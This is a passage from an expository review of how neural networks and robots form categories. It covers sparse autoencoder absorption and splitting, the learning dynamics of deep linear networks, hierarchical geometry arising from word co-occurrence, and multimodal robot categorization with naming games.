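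Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. A latent for "blue square" therefore doesn't show that the network treats blue squares as a category.

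Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it chose the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions.

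Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The level at which a dictionary divides things up depends partly on the size the researcher chose, whereas the basic level for people depends on what they know.

### Absorption

Splitting produces more latents than the researcher expected, but absorption makes a latent miss members of its own category. We can see why with "animal" and "elephant". Let a be the animal direction and e the direction that distinguishes elephants from other animals. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The vector for an elephant is a + e, as in Park and colleagues' layout. For simplicity, let the vector for any other animal be a.

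The natural solution has one latent for a and one for e, and both are active for an elephant. But the autoencoder can change the elephant latent's decoder direction from e to a + e. That latent can then reconstruct an elephant alone. To switch the animal latent off for elephants, the autoencoder changes its encoder direction from a to a − e. For an elephant the dot product is (a − e) · (a + e) = 1 − 1 = 0, while for any other animal it is (a − e) · a = 1. Both solutions reconstruct every vector perfectly:

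| Solution | Input | Animal latent | Elephant latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Elephant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate | Other animal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Elephant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Other animal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If 5 percent of inputs are elephants and 20 percent are other animals, the average activity is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.25 with absorption. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so absorption has the lower loss for any positive λ. Designers often fix the decoder directions at length 1. The elephant latent then has to reach about 1.41 to reconstruct a + e, which is still less than the total activity of 2 with separate latents.

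Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily as the solution moves from separate latents to full absorption. The proof covers only solutions of this form, so they also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), it absorbed the parent into the child. Even when the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent had an activation of only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

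The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect if the researchers had already removed the probe's direction from it.

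Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and their measure probably undercounts it because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Because of absorption, someone who relied on an "animal" latent to find texts about animals could miss texts about elephants. People hesitate over unusual members of a category, but these gaps have little to do with typicality. A latent can miss a very ordinary member because that member has its own latent.

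Absorption also makes it harder to reconstruct a hierarchy from latents. Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. In the elephant example, this rule fails to identify the animal latent as the parent of the elephant latent, because the animal latent is off whenever the elephant latent is on. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that the rule can also identify false parents, since a latent that is active very often will look like the parent of many unrelated ones.

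Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use the word "absorption", but for children that disappear into their parent. Suppose that k members of a category occur together and that each has a distinctive part of length α, at right angles to the others. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, separate latents cost λk. A single parent latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when:

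λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.33 for four. For a single member, the parent latent never gives a lower loss. On artificial data, trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 conditions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea on word families in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent than its children, and expected this advantage to shrink as the threshold rose. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the two were correlated at −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another, and random groups of words did not reproduce these correlations. But they had abandoned the measure they originally planned because it depended mainly on family size. Their interventions are also ambiguous, because adding a child's direction made the model more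 likely to name the parent, just as adding the parent's direction did. We would expect this if the child's direction contains the parent's, so the test can't single out the parent.

### The geometry each design assumes

An autoencoder can also miss a category because of the shape of the region in which each latent is active. In the standard design, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which can't separate medium-sized things from both small and large ones. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues showed in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design works well only for categories with a certain layout. TopK autoencoders can separate categories that lie at different angles, but they use the same number of latents for every input, however complex its category is.

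To test this, they made clusters of points on a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent is active for every member of a cluster and for nothing else. The best latents of the standard design scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one it could not. In a second test, with clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK autoencoders reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

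Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close a vector is to a stored point, much like the prototype account. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On vectors from DINOv2, an image network, it also had the best latents for ten classes of photographs, and some were perfect, such as the one for French horns. However, a distance-based design should find compact clusters, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it suits every category.

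Curved layouts are harder for sparse autoencoders to capture. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors for days of the week, years and colours lie on curves or curved surfaces. Each latent covered one stretch of a curve and overlapped a lot with others, and none of the designs represented a curve with a small, fixed group of latents. Some of the latents for years matched the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

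Someone looking at one of these latents might conclude that the model has a category of years ending in 7 and miss the curve the latent belongs to. Intervening on the latent could also push the vector off the curve, to a point that ordinary text doesn't produce. When Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors from the centre of one day's vectors towards the centre of another's, the model's answers changed smoothly. They also grouped latents by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, but they call the method a workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

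### Comparisons with random directions

Even a dictionary that reconstructs vectors well may contain few of the network's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variation. One design, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.

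Another benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), pairs each latent with a different true direction and measures how closely they align. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the average cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 when features were arranged in a hierarchy. These tests assume that real networks, like the artificial data, are built from sparse sums of directions. If autoencoders fail even when that assumption is true, any claim that they succeed on real networks needs separate evidence.

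Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. In some they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, and in others they allowed each decoder direction to move only slightly from a random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the handicapped versions did almost as well:

| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
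| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions of latents fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known categories with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that a convincing name and a good score on these tests are weak evidence that a latent matches a category in the model. They don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless, because the handicapped versions could still learn a great deal. For example, a direction in the mildest version could turn by up to about 37 degrees.

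### When a model has a category

People use a concept to sort things into a category and to draw conclusions about them, so evidence that a model has the category "animal" should cover both uses. A probe or group of latents should pick out animals that weren't used to build it, including elephants and penguins. It should do this much better than the same method does for arbitrary groups of words, and the test items should separate things that tend to occur together, such as birds and branches.

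Removing the animal direction from the vector for "elephant" should then make the model less likely to conclude that elephants breathe, without changing what it writes about their colour. Adding the direction to the vector for "truck" should make the model more likely to conclude that trucks breathe. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect, as should the part of the mammal direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals. If these results hold for many animals and several kinds of question, it is reasonable to say that the model has the category, whether it lies along one direction or is spread across fifty latents.

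Existing studies meet parts of this standard. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model used the "starts with S" direction to name the first letter of "short", which is strong evidence about one word and one kind of question. Park and colleagues' tests of their animal vector show that the last layer groups animal words when the model predicts the next word, but not that the model makes inferences about animals.

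Showing that a model lacks a category is much harder than showing that it has one. A latent could be missing because of absorption, a small dictionary or the wrong geometry, and a failed probe may only mean that a flat boundary can't separate the category at that layer. The strongest evidence would be that the model also fails to tell members from nonmembers in its answers.

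## How categories form during training

Before training, a network has no category of animals or birds. It forms these categories as it adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, and it often forms the broad ones first. *Semantic Cognition*, a 2004 book by the psychologists Rogers and McClelland, describes a small network trained to predict the properties of animals and plants, such as whether a canary can fly. In a middle layer, the network's vectors for animals first separated from those for plants. Birds then separated from fish, and trees from flowers, followed by individual items. This order is called progressive differentiation.

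The simulation showed the order in which categories form but did not explain it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explained it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* by studying a network simple enough to solve exactly.

### Why strong patterns come first

Their network predicts the properties of an item, such as a canary, by applying two tables of weights in turn. It is linear, meaning that each unit passes on its total unchanged, even when the total is negative. A single table could make the same predictions, because two linear steps in a row amount to one, but the second table changes how the network learns.

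The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the training data into patterns that each link a group of items to a group of properties. One pattern might link animals to moving and plants to having roots. Each pattern has a singular value, s, which measures how much of the data the pattern accounts for. If the weights start small, the network learns each pattern separately, and the pattern's strength in the network, a, rises from a small value a₀ to s.

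With two tables, a is in effect the product of one weight from each table. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights are about equal, then:

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a) / τ

The constant τ is larger when training takes smaller steps. While a is close to zero, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s/τ, so patterns with large singular values get ahead. The full learning curve is:

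a(t) = s · exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This curve is nearly flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning a pattern takes about (τ/s) · ln(s/a₀), so doubling s roughly halves the time.

With one table, the rate of change is (s − a)/τ, so each step closes the same fraction of every pattern's remaining gap, and the network learns all the patterns at about the same time. Progressive differentiation therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

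### A worked example

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose the network has to learn seven properties of them:

| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

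We can find the singular values by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, shares two of them with the salmon, and shares one with each plant. For the pattern that treats all four items alike, we add these numbers to get 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the singular value is √7, or about 2.65. For animals against plants, we subtract what the canary shares with the plants, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and a singular value of about 1.73. For canary against salmon, 3 − 2 = 1, and the same goes for oak against rose. (A common scaling factor would change the speed of learning but not the order.)

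With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of each pattern at these times:

| Pattern | Singular value | Two tables | One table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

The delay between patterns leads to temporary mistakes. After learning only the first pattern, the network predicts flying at a strength of 0.25 for every item, because one item in four flies. The second pattern raises this to 0.5 for both animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants. Only the third pattern separates the canary, at 1, from the salmon, at 0. Because the network's learning of these patterns overlaps in time, its prediction that salmon fly peaks at about 0.38 in this example before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare these mistakes to children's false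 beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from direct experience. A network with one table never makes this mistake, because it learns all the patterns at the same rate and their contributions to the salmon prediction cancel.

The same process changes what the network infers. Suppose it learns that oaks have some new property. If it has learned only the first pattern, it extends the property fully to all four items, since their vectors are still the same. Once it has learned the second pattern, it extends the property fully to roses but only at a strength of 0.21 to the animals. Once it has learned all the patterns, the strengths are 0.37 for roses and 0.14 for the animals.

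These four items could be a special case, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed a model of evolution in which each feature passes down a family tree and has a small chance of changing along every branch. In the data this produces, broader divisions have larger singular values, so a deep linear network that starts with small weights learns them first.

### Which categories a network can learn

Learning a category involves an old circular problem, because finding its members requires knowing which features matter, which in turn requires knowing the members. Saxe and colleagues showed that a deep linear network solves both problems together if the category is coherent enough. A category may be too small or too faint for the network to learn.

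Suppose that a category's typical features each appear in a member with probability p, and that features appear elsewhere with probability q. The category's coherence is:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · (members × typical features) / √(all items × all features)

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn it at all. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first fraction equals 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category with 40 members and 40 typical features then has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 members and 30 typical features, coherence falls to 0.71, and the network can't distinguish the category from noise.

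The theory also gives a precise version of family resemblance. An item's typicality is how well its features match the prototype, and the prototype is the average of all the items, weighted by their typicality. Earlier psychologists often had to choose the weights themselves, but in this theory the statistics of the whole dataset determine them.

### How far the order matches children's

Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Long periods with little change can be followed by abrupt reorganisation, like the flat and steep parts of the learning curve. Children's inferences usually become more specific with age. A young child who learns that canaries are warm-blooded may assume the same of distantly related animals, while an older child assumes it only of closer relatives.

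The similarity is weaker for names, since people learn basic-level names such as "bird" before broader ones such as "animal". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tasks involve older children, whereas the evidence for broad distinctions comes from infants who can't yet talk. This is a fair answer for children, but people also often learn the basic level first in experiments with artificial categories, even when the experimenters control how often each item appears. On data from the evolution model, the theory always predicts that the broadest categories are learned first. It can predict that the middle level comes first if categories at that level differ strongly from one another, so testing whether it explains the basic level requires measuring the similarities that children encounter.

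The network also has an easier task than a child because it has a separate input for each item and never has to recognise a canary by sight. Because it is linear, it can't infer causes or adjust which properties matter to the context. It could not account for people's judgement that a raccoon disguised as a skunk is still a raccoon.

According to Barez and colleagues, how often a word appears in the training text is the main predictor of when a language model learns it. The age at which a child learns a word also depends on how concrete and how long the word is.

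### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

A language model doesn't receive a table of properties, but text contains a similar kind of information, because related words tend to appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* shows that this alone can produce a hierarchical layout. The theory starts from a score for each pair of words:

M = (P(both) − P(first) · P(second)) / (½ · (P(both) + P(first) · P(second)))

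The score for a pair of words is the difference between the probability that they appear close together and the probability expected if they were unrelated, divided by the average of the two. The expected probability is the product of the words' separate probabilities. Two words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts score 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Earlier work had shown how to calculate the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, from the strongest patterns in the table of these scores.

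The researchers then assumed that the score depends only on how many steps separate two words in WordNet, and that it falls as this distance grows. In real text, the average score fell roughly exponentially with distance, although individual pairs varied around the average.

Suppose "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", which divide into "flower" and "tree" and into "bird" and "fish". If the table depends only on distance in the tree, swapping the whole plant and animal branches leaves it unchanged, as does swapping "bird" and "fish". Because of these symmetries, we can choose the patterns so that each one either treats all words at the same level alike or contrasts the two halves of one branch. The researchers proved that the strongest pattern has the same sign for every word, and that the leading contrast within a larger branch is at least as strong as the one within a smaller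 branch, since it can draw on more words.

For this family of words, the researchers fitted the curve 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · distance). This curve gives the leading patterns strengths of 3.47 for all the words together, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. The order is the same as in the canary example, although the method used no information about what any of these things can do.

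To test the theory more widely, the researchers sampled families of 15 words from WordNet, each with three levels of two-way splits. They measured how closely the leading patterns in the words' vectors matched the predicted ones. Vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the language model in Park and colleagues' study, matched the predictions much better than the same vectors with the words shuffled.

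The predicted vectors also reproduced the nearly right angles between the vector for a parent category and the vectors for what distinguishes its children. Park and colleagues had derived these angles from what a category vector ought to do when a model uses it. The co-occurrence theory shows that a model could have them without a special mechanism for hierarchy, though the model may still use them. The proofs cover word2vec rather than how language models train, and the researchers left out ambiguous words, for which context matters most.

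The theory describes how the vectors are arranged after training and doesn't cover the order in which they formed. Saxe's result makes it plausible that stronger patterns also appear earlier, but confirming this for Gemma would require measurements during training.

### Learning what members are like

A model may place airplanes near other vehicles and still fail to predict when airplanes are fast. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studies how language models learn features of a category, such as airplanes being fast, and separates three abilities. Memorisation means completing "Airplanes are" with "fast". Generalisation means extending the feature to red airplanes but not to slow ones. Contextual flexibility means raising the feature's probability for airplanes with strong engines and lowering it for those with broken engines.

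Their score is the log probability of the expected word minus that of the model's most probable word. If "fast" has a probability of 0.02 and the leading word has 0.2, the score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. A score of 0 means that the expected word is the leading one. The scores should have this order:

strong engines > no context ≳ red > broken engines > slow

Mun and colleagues tested 199 pairs of a category and a feature on ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Half the pairs came from earlier studies of people, including stereotypes about nationality and gender, and the rest from the models' own output. A model would pass each comparison about half the time by chance:

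| Expected ranking | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Strengthening context above no context | 81.9% in the smallest Pythia, 49.7% in the largest OLMo |
| No context at least about equal to irrelevant context | 71.4% in the smallest Pythia, up to 95.5% in larger ones |
| Irrelevant context above weakening context | 44.7% to 58.3% |
| Weakening context above contradiction | 10.1% to 24.1% |

Larger models seem to favour the bare statement over any longer version, which may explain the results in both of the first two rows. Mun and colleagues attribute this preference to memorisation. A model that failed to extend "fast" to red airplanes would also pass the second comparison, so the 95.5 percent is weak evidence of generalisation.

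The last row is hard to interpret as well. Models usually gave "fast" a higher score after "slow airplanes" than after "airplanes with broken engines", perhaps because opposites often appear together in text. For pigs, the examples meant to weaken "intelligent" were toy and plastic pigs, and it isn't obvious that "intelligent" should score higher after these than after "unintelligent pigs". The near-chance results from comparing weakening contexts with irrelevant ones are stronger evidence that the models adjust poorly to context.

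### How the training text affects learning

Mun and colleagues next looked at how the models' training text expressed each feature. A passage could repeat the general claim, describe a particular member that has the feature, mention an exception, or give a context that strengthens or weakens the feature. The researchers used a language model to sort up to 4,000 passages for each pair, and its labels fully matched a person's on 83 percent of a test sample.

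Pairs with more strengthening contexts tended to have higher pass rates, but the correlation never exceeded 0.21, or about 4 percent of the variation. The strength of the association between category and feature in the text correlated with pass rates only in larger models, and by at most 0.14. Pairs with more plain repetition or more exceptions tended to have slightly lower pass rates. Only two of these correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the existing models give little basis for conclusions about cause.

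The researchers therefore trained a model with 68 million weights on simple children's stories, to which they added invented categories. Valins were poor and pezzdens were fast. They trained different versions of the model on different kinds of story about these categories.

Repetition was enough for the model to memorise a claim. The version trained only on general claims completed "The valins are" with "poor". In 90 percent of comparisons, it scored the bare statement at least about as high as the statement in an irrelevant context, but strengthening contexts raised the score in only 3 percent. With stories in which the feature depended on context, strengthening contexts raised the score in 62 percent of comparisons, and the bare statement scored at least about as high as irrelevant contexts in 35 percent. Stories about exceptions largely removed the default, and the bare statement scored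 that high in only 17 percent of comparisons.

A mixture of all the kinds had the highest overall pass rate, at 0.51, against 0.49 for context-dependent stories and about 0.47 for repetition. Ordering the mixture from easy to hard gave 0.49, which was not clearly different from random order. These gaps are small, and the reported margins of error don't measure how much results would vary between training runs, because they come from successive checkpoints.

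All versions ranked irrelevant contexts above weakening ones at least 86 percent of the time, even the version trained only on repetition, whose training text never mentioned a valin who wasn't poor. A simpler explanation is that any unfamiliar phrase between "valins" and "poor" lowered the score, which would also explain why strengthening contexts almost never raised it. The experiment supports the claim that repetition alone teaches a rigid association, but it provides much weaker evidence that a varied mixture teaches a flexible one.

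### Surface features before abstract ones

To see which features form first, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that take in vectors from several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share one set of latents. Separate sparse autoencoders would be hard to compare, because a latent in one has no automatic match in another. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights in the crosscoder, so a latent can be strong at one checkpoint and nearly absent at another.

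They studied how models learn to match verbs to subjects, as in "the vans are" rather than "the vans is". Pythia 1B went from near chance to over 90 percent correct between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much switching off each latent would change the model's preference for the correct word, and then calculated what share of that latent's total effect fell at each of three checkpoints:

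| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model relied more on particular word endings that often mark a plural. Later it relied more on groups of words that share a grammatical role or meaning but may be spelled quite differently. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift from features of single languages to features that several languages share. Barez and colleagues describe two other studies in which surface features also formed before abstract ones.

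The names of these latents are no more reliable than the names of other latents. The table also shows shares rather than sizes, so a latent whose share falls may still have a large effect. One of the latest latents responded to prepositions, so not every late latent was abstract in an interesting sense.

Unlike progressive differentiation, this order runs from narrow to broad, since a latent for "-ans" is much narrower than one for plural nouns. Both orders fit a general tendency that Barez and colleagues report, in which networks learn simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur, before more complex ones. A common word ending can be a strong, simple pattern even if it covers few words. Saxe's network can also identify each item from the start, while a language model has to learn what to do with each piece of text. Bayazit and colleagues followed grammatical features,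 however, so their results don't show whether a language model separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

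## How robots form categories from their own senses

A robot can learn about rattles and shampoo bottles by picking them up, squeezing them, shaking them and turning them around to see the other side, while a language model learns about them only from text. In *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) describe a robot that used ten actions to explore 100 objects and learned to sort them into 20 categories. People had given that robot the correct categories to learn from. Finding categories by itself, as infants seem to do before they can talk, is harder for a robot.

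The categories a robot finds by itself suit its own body at first. Taniguchi and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *umwelt*, the world as an animal experiences it through its own senses and movements. A robot hand with many pressure sensors may distinguish two cups that feel the same to a robot with fewer sensors. The robot's categories also have numbers instead of names, and one robot's "category 3" may contain quite different things from another's.

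*Robot Concept Acquisition Based on Interaction Between Probabilistic and Deep Generative Models* defines a concept as a category that combines several senses and lets the robot use what one sense has detected to infer what another would detect. For example, a robot with a concept of rattles should expect a noise when it sees a rattle.

### From sensor readings to categories

The best-known method for forming categories from a robot's own senses is multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), which Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and other Japanese roboticists developed from a method for sorting documents by topic. The original method treats a document as an unordered collection of words, each from one of the document's topics. MLDA replaces documents with objects, topics with categories, and words with what the robot sees, hears and feels.

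In *Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot*, Araki, Nakamura and colleagues built a robot that held a small table in one hand, put an object on it with the other, and took 36 pictures from different sides. It also grasped the object five times with a hand that had 162 pressure sensors, and shook it while a microphone in the hand recorded the sound. To turn these readings into something the robot could count, a program compared each small patch of a picture with 500 standard patterns and recorded the closest one. It did the same for sound with 50 patterns and for touch with 15. Each object became a list of how often each pattern occurred. These counts don't record where on the object a pattern was, which helps because the hand rarely grips the same spot twice.

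MLDA assumes hidden categories produced the counts. Each object has a mixture of categories, such as 90 percent category 1 and 10 percent category 2. Each category has a probability distribution for each sense, so category 1 might often look round, usually rattle and nearly always feel hard. The model produces each feature of an object by picking a category from the object's mixture, then picking a feature from that category's distribution for the relevant sense. *SERKET* (2017), which describes how to connect such models, sets out the same process.

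The robot observes only the features, so it has to work backwards to the mixtures and distributions. Araki and colleagues did this with Gibbs sampling, which starts with a guess about which category produced each feature and revises the guesses one at a time. For a single feature of an object, the probability of category k is proportional to:

(n(object, k) + α) · (n(feature, k) + π) / (n(sense, k) + W · π)

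Here n(object, k) is the number of the object's other features currently in category k. Across all objects, n(feature, k) is the number of times the same feature is in category k, and n(sense, k) is the total number of features from that sense in category k. W is the number of possible features for the sense, and the small constants α and π keep any probability from being zero.

Suppose that the feature being assigned is a rattling sound, and that 7 of the object's other features are in category 1 and 3 are in category 2. Rattles make up 20 of the 40 other sounds in category 1 and 2 of the 40 in category 2. If we ignore the small constants, category 1 scores 7 × 20/40 = 3.5 and category 2 scores 3 × 2/40 = 0.15. The probability that the rattle came from category 1 is therefore 3.5/3.65, or about 0.96.

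The program repeats this step for every feature of every object until the counts settle. Features that occur in the same objects tend to end up in the same category, which groups similar objects together. The robot thus learns a category's members and its typical features at the same time, without any labels.

The resulting categories resemble those in the prototype account, because each one summarizes how its members usually look, sound and feel. Membership is also graded, so an object that is 50 percent category 1 and 50 percent category 2 is a borderline case of both.

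### Predicting one sense from another

Once the robot has these summaries, it can use sight to predict sound. It works out from the object's appearance how probable each category is, multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance that the category rattles, and adds the results:

P(rattle | sight) = the sum of P(rattle | k) · P(k | sight) over every category k

If sight gives 0.9 for category 1 and 0.1 for category 2, and these rattle with probability 0.8 and 0.1, then:

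P(rattle | sight) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The full calculation also averages over the robot's uncertainty about the object's mixture. If the robot treats words as an extra "sense", the same formula predicts which words a person would use for the object. *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021) notes that a robot can also use the formula in reverse to recall an image from a word.

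The robot can then check its prediction by shaking the object. Suppose it hears nothing, and assume for simplicity that each object belongs to only one category. An object in category 1 is silent with probability 0.2, and one in category 2 with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of the two categories, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.18 and 0.09. The probability of category 1 therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or about 0.67. If the object had rattled, the probability would have risen to about 0.99.

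Shaking helps the robot tell the two categories apart because objects in one rattle more often than objects in the other. If both rattled equally often, the robot would learn nothing about the category from shaking and would do better to squeeze the object. *Multimodal Hierarchical Dirichlet Process-based Active Perception* (2015) studies how a robot chooses its next action, a choice that doesn't arise for a model that receives a fixed set of photographs or a fixed text.

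### How closely the categories match human ones

Araki and colleagues tested their robot on 50 household objects, including plastic bottles, shampoo, yarn, plush toys, biscuits and floor cleaner. They first asked nine people to sort the objects into 8 to 14 groups by whatever criteria they liked. The people agreed most when they made 11 groups, so the researchers told the robot to find 11 categories and counted the most common human sorting as correct.

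Volunteers had also described the objects in words, and the researchers gave the robot these descriptions for some of the objects. The robot could learn from all the objects together, or from one at a time, discarding each object's data afterwards. Its agreement with the human sorting was:

| Method | Words for 5 objects | Words for 20 objects | Words for all 39 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
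| All objects together | 76% | 82% | 100% |
| One object at a time | 69% | 85% | 92% |

With few words, the robot tended to group plastic bottles with shampoo because they sound alike when shaken, and yarn with plush toys because they feel alike. These categories are sensible for a robot whose only information about objects comes from handling them. People keep shampoo apart from drinks, presumably because they know what each is for, but the robot had never used either.

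The robot could also suggest words for objects it had not trained on. It gave about three words for each, and at best 79 percent of them were right. It confused instant noodles with a similar-looking spray can and wrongly suggested "hard". Words like "red" got low probabilities for every object because red things were spread across several categories. Taniguchi and colleagues describe later versions of MLDA that deal with this by giving some senses more weight, so that a robot can form categories such as soft things or green things alongside bottles and toys.

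Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that a robot doesn't necessarily need human language to form human-like categories. Araki's figures only weakly support this. Even the lowest figures are for a robot given words for five objects, and a description such as "plastic bottle" nearly names the category. People also supplied the number 11. When the robot learned from one object at a time, it also kept several versions of its model and favored those that best predicted people's words. With words for 15 objects, this raised its accuracy from 73 to 83 percent.

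Nakamura, Araki and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal Object Categorization Based on Hierarchical Dirichlet Process by a Robot*, removed some of this help by using a version of the model that estimates the number of categories from the data, and they also report human-like categories. *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery based on Double Articulation Analysis with Co-occurrence cues* (2022) cites evidence that MLDA's categories are closer to people's than categories formed from one sense alone. Hearing and touch therefore probably help on the whole, even though they caused some of the errors above.

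### How robots come to share names

Two robots that formed their categories separately can't talk about them until they share words for them. Luc Steels began studying this problem in the 1990s using language games, in which robots or simulated agents develop shared words by repeatedly naming things they can both perceive. He and his colleagues used these games to study words for places and colours, and later worked with Sony's robot dog AIBO. Hagiwara, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization* that this work didn't explain how each robot builds its categories from raw sensor data.

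Hagiwara's model treats two robots much as MLDA treats two senses. In MLDA, one hidden category accounts for both how an object looks and how it feels. In Hagiwara's model, one hidden word accounts for the categories that robots A and B each put the object in. A program that could read both robots' internal numbers could find good words by Gibbs sampling, but the robots can't read each other's numbers, so they play a naming game instead.

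In each round, both robots look at the same object. The speaker picks a word at random, favouring words that fit its own category for the object. The listener compares this word with the one it currently uses for the object, and accepts the new word with probability:

min(1, P(listener's category | new word) / P(listener's category | current word))

Suppose the listener has put the object in its category 4 and calls it "b". In its experience, 60 percent of the things called "b" are in category 4, but only 30 percent of those called "f" are. If the speaker says "f", the listener accepts that name with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If 90 percent of the things called "f" were in category 4, the ratio would be above 1 and the listener would always accept the name. The robots go through all the objects this way and then swap roles.

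This rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. Write A(w) for how well word w fits the speaker's category and B(w) for how well it fits the listener's. A word that suits both robots should have a high value of A(w) · B(w). The algorithm compares these values for the new and current words, and then corrects for the fact that the speaker is more likely to propose words that suit itself:

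[A(new) · B(new)] / [A(current) · B(current)] × A(current) / A(new) = B(new) / B(current)

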